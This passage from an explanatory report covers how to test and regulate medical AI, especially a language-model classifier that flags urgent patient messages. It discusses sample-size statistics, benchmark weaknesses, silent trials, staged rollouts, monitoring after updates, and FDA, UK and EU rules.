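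The required size follows from a short calculation. If a classifier misses a share p of all emergencies, the chance that it catches every one of n emergencies in a test is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately

p = 3 / n.

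If the classifier misses none of 300 emergencies, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. If 1% of messages are emergencies, finding 300 emergencies takes about 30,000 messages.

| Emergencies in the test, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

With one miss in 300 emergencies, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the clinics would need about 475 emergencies in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%. The formula assumes that the messages are independent, so ten messages from one patient with chest pain provide less evidence than ten messages from different patients.

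The clinics can't save much work by reading only a sample of the unflagged messages. If the classifier flags about 1,800 of the 30,000 messages and misses 1% of the emergencies, three missed emergencies would be among more than 28,000 unflagged messages. A random tenth of those would most likely contain none of them. The test needs fewer messages where serious problems are more common. Basu and colleagues left out purely administrative messages and found hazards in 8.2% of the rest, so about 3,600 such messages would contain 300 hazards.

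Results for each patient group need the same calculation. Only 62 of Basu's 1,679 patients were recorded as Hispanic, compared with 29% of people on Medicaid nationally. If those patients wrote as often as the others and had hazards at the same rate, they accounted for about six of the 165 hazards. A tool that caught all six could miss up to 39% of hazards in that group. Basu and colleagues flag any group with fewer than 30 hazards as too small for reliable conclusions, but even a tool that caught 30 out of 30 could miss up to 10%.

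The classifier fails this check if it clearly misses more than 1% overall, or if it does much worse for one group. If a group is too small to judge, the clinics can collect more messages from it or leave it out of the written purpose for now.

### Why a thousand benchmark questions can't give this assurance

A benchmark of 1,000 messages with the same mix as the clinics' inbox would contain about ten emergencies. Even if a system caught all ten, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 26%.

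The benchmark's builders could include 1,000 emergencies instead, which would lower the limit to 0.3%, but only for emergencies like those in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards in physicians' scripted cases but 32% of those in patients' real messages, and adding more scripted cases would not have revealed the second figure. The answer key may also contain errors. At MedQA's estimated rate, 29 of 1,000 recorded answers would be wrong, nearly three times as many errors as the clinics will accept from the classifier.

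Better benchmarks would still help a clinic choose which models to test locally. Chen and colleagues scored 56 medical benchmarks against their criteria and found the same weaknesses in many of them.

| Weakness | Benchmarks (of 56) |
|---|---|
| Didn't address the risk that models had trained on the questions | 49 |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 |
| No clear audit or expert review of the data | 31 |
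| Not aligned with formal medical standards, such as diagnosis codes | 28 |
| Safety and fairness not part of the design | 25 |
| Measured only one thing, such as accuracy | 19 |

A language model first scored each benchmark, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then corrected the scores. They used only public documents, so a team that checked its data but didn't write about it would have scored badly. The poor result in the first row is still hard to excuse, because the remedies are easy. Benchmark builders can add a unique marker string to their files so that AI companies can recognise the test and exclude it from training, or they can use only questions written after a certain date.

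The later criteria cover whether a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, whether it tests robustness and the ability to express uncertainty, and whether anyone maintains it. Maintenance matters most for the answer key because guidelines change.

### Missing details, other wordings and no fixed answers

A model can pass a test on tidy messages and still fail when a patient words things differently. The clinics can check for this with little extra work by rewording the 300 emergency messages they have already labelled.

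A clinician could rewrite each message in everyday language without changing the facts. The classifier should still flag it, and changing its label from urgent to routine on more than three messages would use up the whole error allowance. The clinician could also write versions that omit a key detail. For example, "My left arm has felt weak since breakfast, and I need a refill" might become "I haven't felt right since breakfast, and I need a refill". The shorter message isn't enough to diagnose a stroke, but the classifier should pass it to a nurse rather than file it under refills. The clinics should stop if it confidently marks such messages as routine.

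Nananukul and Kejriwal's recommendation to withhold answer options applies to models that answer questions. A classifier always has a fixed list of categories, so the closest equivalent is to test it on messages that don't fit the list, such as a photo without text or a message about someone else. Such messages do cause errors. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026), from a Johns Hopkins team, describes a "sandbox", a closed system in which staff can try out models on real past messages without touching live medical records. The team ran GPT-4.1 on 6,941 messages from 497 patients. In some cases, the model labeled a message as written by a relative when the patient had only mentioned a spouse. If a classifier mixes up the writer and the person who is ill, help could go to the wrong patient.

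### When the classifier should hand over to a person

A calibrated score lets the clinics set a rule for uncertain cases. For example, messages with a low score could stay in the normal queue, those with a high score could go to the top, and a nurse could read the ones in between within an hour.

The cut-offs have to work on new messages. Basu and colleagues tested a decision system that was already in use at the patient network. They tuned one version's cut-off for high sensitivity on a separate set of messages from the same network, then left it unchanged. On the test messages, that version caught four of the 165 hazards. Another version, which penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, caught 154 but flagged 91% of all messages.

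They also tried using disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. A clinician would read any message that at least two of thirteen tools had flagged, and the rest would need no action. This caught 94% of the hazards, but clinicians had to read 878 of every 1,000 messages. The 244 messages that the rule cleared contained ten hazards, a rate of 4.1%, which is half the rate in the whole inbox.

The messages that the classifier labels safe should include almost no emergencies, and the uncertain group has to be small enough for nurses to read in time. If the clinics can't find cut-offs that meet both conditions, the scores don't separate the messages well enough for the classifier to be used.

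### Testing with the people who will use it

Bean and colleagues call for systematic tests with diverse, real users before public release. The classifier's users are nurses, and their reaction to its flags is as important as the flags. A nurse who trusts the tool may read unflagged messages less carefully.

The Johns Hopkins team showed its sandbox to physicians, a nurse who triages messages, and a group that included care partners and patient advocates. These reviewers wanted more information about each patient to judge the output, and pointed out that opening the tool required some familiarity with Python, a programming language. Such sessions are good for finding practical problems, but they don't measure mistakes.

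In a small experiment, half of the nurses could sort a past inbox with the classifier's flags and half without them. The inbox would include some emergencies that the classifier had missed. The clinics should not go ahead with the classifier if the nurses with the flags miss more emergencies overall, even if they finish sooner.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases, but staff and patients don't see its output. The trial can catch failures that come from the live data feed rather than from the model. For instance, an update to the message portal might cut off long messages, so the classifier never receives a last line that mentions chest pain.

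*The silent trial*, from 2022, describes a failure in an imaging model, not a language model. The model predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial, where its predictions did not affect patients' care. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the share with a blockage on each side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

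Live testing can also confirm earlier results. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An older program scores each patient, and a language model reads the notes only when that score is close to the cut-off. On new patients, the system performed about as well as it had on past records, even though notes are often incomplete while a patient is still being treated.

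*AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials before randomised trials, which are expensive. It suggests measuring something that happens soon and is linked to the outcome that matters. The clinics could record how long each emergency waited for a nurse and how much sooner the classifier would have brought it to the top. One month would include about 100 emergencies, which is too few to prove a 1% miss rate but enough to detect a collapse in performance like the one in the kidney study. The clinics should stop if the miss rate is clearly higher than in the test on past messages or if flags exceed the monthly limit of 1,000.

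The clinicians who label the messages during the trial will sometimes find an emergency that staff overlooked. They need a way to contact the patient immediately, even if the trial is then not completely silent.

Published silent trials vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most of these reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value, but far fewer compared the output with what clinicians found in the same patients. No formal guidelines existed for running such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes this lack of guidance as concerning because AI models can be unpredictable in real clinics without thorough testing.

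### A staged rollout with a comparison group

The first live use can be small and closely supervised. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE about their symptoms, and their doctors received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

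A physician watched each of the 100 chats live through screen sharing. The physicians had four written reasons to stop a chat: immediate concern that someone would come to harm, significant distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm from the conversation, or a request from the patient. They didn't have to stop any. After each chat, the physician spoke with the patient to correct any errors.

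AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Independent clinicians who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its plans and the doctors' as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

None of the 100 chats were stopped, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English, and anyone who could only use a phone. The study is good evidence that supervised chats are workable for the remaining patients. It provides little evidence about emergencies, and it had no comparison group.

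A larger rollout needs a comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell how much a tool contributed to an improvement, as with Kaiser Permanente's message tool. The clinics in the example could introduce the classifier at half of their sites, chosen at random, and compare how long emergencies wait. They should stop the rollout if emergencies wait longer at the sites with the classifier, or if reviewers find that a patient was seriously harmed because the classifier didn't flag a message.

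The Kenyan trial is the best published example of this step. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer can't forget the tool's advice between one patient and the next. An independent review of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths found no link to the tool. The researchers warn that finding no difference in such rare events isn't evidence that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. A wrong setting also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits.

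Of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, only three had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). The count covers all kinds of AI devices, not just language models.

### Monitoring and retesting after updates

A system that passed every check can still get worse when patients, message formats or the model change. Researchers have published little about how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review.

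In the example, nurses still read every message, so they can report each emergency the classifier missed. At a miss rate of 1%, they would find about one a month. The clinics could agree to switch the classifier off after four missed emergencies in one month. A classifier that still met the limit would trigger this rule in about 2% of months. If the miss rate had risen to 5%, the clinics would switch it off in the first month about three times out of four. This works only if the nurses keep reading the unflagged messages carefully, so a second nurse should recheck a sample.

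Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because performance depends on the model version. They tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and a journal accepted their paper in June 2026. By then, other researchers had run a trial with GPT-5.4. If every new version needed a new trial, the results would always be out of date.

Much of the testing is quick to repeat, however. The clinics can run a new version on the 30,000 labelled messages in a day or so, for about $1,300 at the Johns Hopkins team's highest estimate of about $0.044 per message. They could then run both the old and new versions on live messages for a few weeks and have clinicians read only the messages on which the versions disagree. A new version that misses emergencies the old one caught shouldn't go live, even if its average score is higher. The clinics also need to add new messages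 to the test set, because a team that keeps choosing versions by the same 300 emergencies will gradually fit its system to them.

A newer version will probably be better on average, as Agweyu and colleagues expect. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught far fewer hazards than GPT-5.5 in the Medicaid messages, so a clinic can't assume that a model will do the clinic's task well just because it is recent. A clinic that stores the weights of its own fine-tuned model can decide when to change it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a version of a model that runs on its servers.

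### Cost, delay and tired reviewers

Labelling is the main expense. If a clinician needs one minute per message, three clinicians who each label 30,000 messages would spend 1,500 hours in total. A small practice with 1,000 messages a month would need two and a half years to receive that many. Several clinics could share the task of finding 300 emergencies, and each could then run a shorter silent trial on its own messages. Clinics where a nurse reads every message the same day anyway could accept a looser limit. With 100 emergencies and a limit of 3%, labelling takes 500 hours.

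A more serious objection to testing is that delay also harms patients. If the classifier could bring emergencies to a nurse many hours sooner, about 100 patients would wait longer than necessary in each month of testing. People with little access to care have the most to gain from such a tool. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. It would be unreasonable to hold a tool used there to a standard that the existing service doesn't meet.

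A fair test would therefore measure how many emergencies staff miss today, which the silent trial can do at the same time. It's also unclear whether people with little access to care would benefit from skipping the tests. Basu's study covered Medicaid patients, who are in this group, and none of the tools was accurate enough to sort their messages without a clinician. Controlled trials can also be quick. The Kenyan trial enrolled its 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and about half of them saw clinicians who had the tool from the start.

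The weakest part of the sequence may be the person who is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes. Suppose nurses working without a tool miss 4 of 100 emergencies. The clinics then introduce a classifier that flags 90 of the 100, and the nurses act on every flag. If the nurses now skim the unflagged messages and notice only half of the other 10 emergencies, they miss 5. The clinics are slightly less safe than before, even though the classifier looks helpful and probably saves time.

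Real reviewers do have such lapses. The experts in the Kenyan trial considered most of the clinical officers' responses to red alerts unjustified. One set-up in Basu's study sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, and only about one in ten of those was a real hazard. Anyone who reads nine false alarms for each real one is likely to become less careful. In the AMIE study, a physician watched each entire chat, but few clinics could do that routinely.

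## What do reporting guidelines and regulators require?

The checks above are proposals, and whether anyone has to carry them out depends on whether the system is being studied or sold. Researchers who publish a study can follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose. Companies that sell a product may have to satisfy a regulator. A carefully reported study doesn't make a product legal to sell, and a product can reach patients without any published study.

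### Reporting a study

The right guideline depends on the type of study. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop, fine-tune or test a language model for a health task, such as Shifa and colleagues' message classifier. CHART (2025) covers tests of chatbots that give health advice, such as the test of ChatGPT Health. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies of AI decision support in live use. CONSORT-AI (2020), which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, fits the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

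| Guideline | Label quality | Calibration | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Labelling instructions, number and background of annotators, their agreement | Only the method behind any probabilities and cut-offs | Name, version, last training date |
| CHART | The standard for a correct answer and the people who judged it | No specific item | Name, version, date of release or update |
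| DECIDE-AI | No specific item | No specific item | Version |
| CONSORT-AI | No specific item | No specific item | Version |

All four cover the model version, which matters because a company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. Ramaswamy and colleagues knew that ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini only because their log recorded it.

Only TRIPOD-LLM discusses labels in detail. Shifa and colleagues did not report an agreement rate for their physicians, and a reviewer using its checklist would have asked for one. But the guideline covers only disclosure, so a team whose annotators barely agreed would comply by publishing the low figure.

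The clearest gap is calibration, because a paper could satisfy CHART without revealing that the chatbot was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. TRIPOD+AI, a related guideline for models that predict a patient's risk, does include calibration among the measures to report.

The two guidelines for live use, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI, focus more on how people use the system. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers describe how staff used the system, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study. Under CONSORT-AI, they explain how the system's output contributed to decisions and what they found when they analysed the system's errors.

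None of the four has legal force.

### When the FDA treats software as a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. A general chatbot isn't automatically a device just because it can diagnose appendicitis.

Since 2016, the law has excluded some decision support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

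1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from lab tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

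A tool that reads a doctor's notes about a patient with a fever and lists three suitable antibiotics, with the guideline behind each, can meet all four criteria. If it recommends only one antibiotic, it fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards a single specific output as a directive. But the agency now says it won't enforce device rules on such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. If the tool also raises an alarm for sepsis, the alarm is a device function, since the doctor would have too little time to check the reasoning. Analysing the patient's X-ray would also be a device function.

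A weakness of the leniency towards single recommendations is that the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a model that confidently gives one wrong answer looks the same to a doctor as a model that gives the only right one. However, the law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the January revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

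Congress limited the exemption to software for professionals, so software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device under the guidance, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The fourth criterion suggests that Congress set this limit because a doctor can look up the guideline and notice that it doesn't fit the patient, while most patients can't.

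A small study of citations by Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggested that doctors may not check the software's output well. In the guidance, the FDA warns about automation bias, including cases where a user fails to act because the software didn't prompt them to. It recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language and tell the user when expected information is missing. The FDA doesn't check the accuracy of tools that qualify for the exemption.

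Even an accurate language model may have trouble meeting the criteria, because the FDA expects recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources that the doctor can inspect. The agency's examples of devices include a tool that ranks depression treatments without giving the doctor the full studies behind the ranking. A product that searches guidelines and cites them has a better case for meeting the criteria than a general model that answers from its training data.

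### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA does not yet have rules specific to generative AI, which produces new text or images. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't change policy.

Testers usually try a representative sample of a program's inputs and outputs, but for generative AI the range may be too large for that to be practical, according to a passage from the paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA's alternative draws on how physicians are trained and assessed. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and its maker would then confirm in clinical use that it performs as intended, according to the FDA's announcement. The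 evidence on exam scores in earlier sections is a good reason to keep the clinical step.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that explains what a blood test measures would rank low on both, and one that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify what evidence each level would require or how the levels correspond to the three existing classes of device.

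Covington also describes two proposals for medical devices built on another company's model. Under the first, the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, even if the model comes from OpenAI or Google. Under the second, the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, which the device maker could then refer to in its application. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

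The FDA had received hundreds of comments but still had to develop its policy in early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Developing the policy could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came several years later.

Accounts differ on whether the FDA has cleared a product of this kind. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. But according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for what it calls the first medical software to use a language model with patients. The FDA may not count the language model as part of the device function it cleared, but this isn't clear from either account.

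Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, makers of certain digital devices can ask the FDA not to enforce premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices in the UK under regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law. Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device whether a doctor or a patient uses it. Much of it falls into the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products.

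In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator work out how to test AI devices that don't fit existing procedures, including tools based on language models. Taking part doesn't replace the normal route to market.

In September 2025, the agency also set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body with no legal powers. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the percentage reflects the views of interested parties rather than the health service as a whole.

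The Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. The government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), presents them as a way to speed up access with proportionate safeguards. The recommendations are advisory, so the 2002 regulations still apply until the government changes them.

### The European Union

EU device law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that supports professionals' decisions. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest of the main classes. Before a device in that class or higher goes on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body must approve the device or its maker's quality system.

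The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document the system, provide for human oversight and state its accuracy. The training and test data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This makes the EU the only one of the three jurisdictions with a general legal duty that directly covers label errors, though the Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require calibrated confidence.

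In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act that would apply to them only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The May 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, did not move them, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, argues that developers must do the same things either way, because the requirements would otherwise have moved into device law. Manufacturers go through one combined procedure for both laws.

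The high-risk duties start on August 2, 2028 for medical devices and on December 2, 2027 for separately listed uses such as recruitment and border control. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review.

According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, some medical software may also be on the list with the earlier date. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital that uses a model for this may not have until 2028 to comply. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

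### Guidance for hospitals and governments

Hospitals buy and configure many of these tools, and device law has few rules on how they should do it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals set up a body to oversee AI, tell patients when AI affects their care, check tools for bias, monitor them once they are in use, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. These steps resemble the local checks proposed earlier, but the guidance sets no numerical limits, such as "at most 1% of emergencies missed". It was voluntary when published, so hospitals didn't lose accreditation for ignoring it.

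The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large general-purpose models in January 2024, with more than 40 recommendations that don't bind governments. WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and that they require independent audits after release when a model is used on a large scale.

### Three products under the rules

Three products that have come up repeatedly are a general chatbot that answers a patient's question, a classifier that flags urgent messages in a hospital, and a text-based decision aid for physicians.

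| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, not offered for a medical purpose | No FDA check | No device check | No device check |
| Classifier that flags emergencies | Probably a device, so FDA rules apply | Probably a device | Probably a device; AI Act duties from 2027 or 2028 if high-risk |
| Decision aid for physicians | No FDA check if it meets the four criteria | Usually a device, often self-certified | Usually a device; notified body now, AI Act duties from August 2028 |

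General-purpose chatbots reach the most people and face the fewest checks. If a man types that it burns when he pees and the model suggests chlamydia, it is doing what a symptom checker does, but device rules generally don't apply because its maker didn't offer it for that purpose. ChatGPT Health is a harder case because it is a product for health questions, yet its terms exclude diagnosis and treatment. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI was holding the product back from the UK and EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures.

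Whether the FDA regulates the classifier depends on its categories. US law does not count software for administrative support of a health care facility as a medical device, so a model that only separates refill requests from appointment requests needs no FDA review. A model that flags possible strokes may be regulated, because the FDA's list of device functions includes software that detects a life-threatening condition from a patient's information and alerts a professional. The clinics in the earlier example could object that their classifier only reorders a queue and names no disease, and the FDA's guidance has no example close to theirs.

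It also leaves open what the FDA would expect of a hospital that builds a classifier for its own use and does not sell it. EU law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without review by a notified body, under conditions that include a quality system and public documentation. In these cases, the hospital's own committee may be the only body to ask how many emergencies the classifier misses.

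The same decision aid can be unregulated in the United States but need a notified body's assessment in the European Union. Even where a check is mandatory, it may not include a trial of whether patients do better. Many US devices get clearance because they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which often requires no such trial.

### Arguments for lighter and stricter rules

Marty Makary, who led the FDA until 2026, argued for tolerating some errors. He told Healthcare Brew in March that society already accepts that Google and ChatGPT sometimes give inaccurate medical information. He told Fox Business that one inaccurate result wouldn't lead the agency to shut down a tool that simply provides information.

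The Oxford experiment came close to testing this comparison. Its results don't show that 2024 chatbots were better than search, or that they sent more people to the wrong place.

Cost is another argument against device rules. In an article opposing their use for wellness chatbots, Reason (2025) points out that registering a device costs $11,423 a year before any spending on testing and paperwork. The fee is trivial for OpenAI, but the testing and paperwork could keep out a small company or a university team. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) adds that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

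Those who want stricter rules object most to the gap in regulation of consumer chatbots. Writing about ChatGPT Health, the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that a company can't escape regulation just by stating that its product isn't for diagnosis. The argument is strong when advertising invites people to share their test results and health records. It is weaker for general chatbots, which people can ask about nearly anything. But a rule that covered only health products might push patients towards general chatbots with fewer safeguards. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient would therefore extend oversight to chatbots however companies market them, according to MedTech Dive.

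When the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression, they also hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for children, adolescents and people at risk of suicide, RAPS reported.

Doctors' groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an interest in shifting liability, but they are right that a clinic can't inspect the training data of a model it rents. However, the developer can't see how the clinic's patients write or whether its nurses still read the unflagged messages, so making developers solely responsible would leave nobody obliged to check those things.
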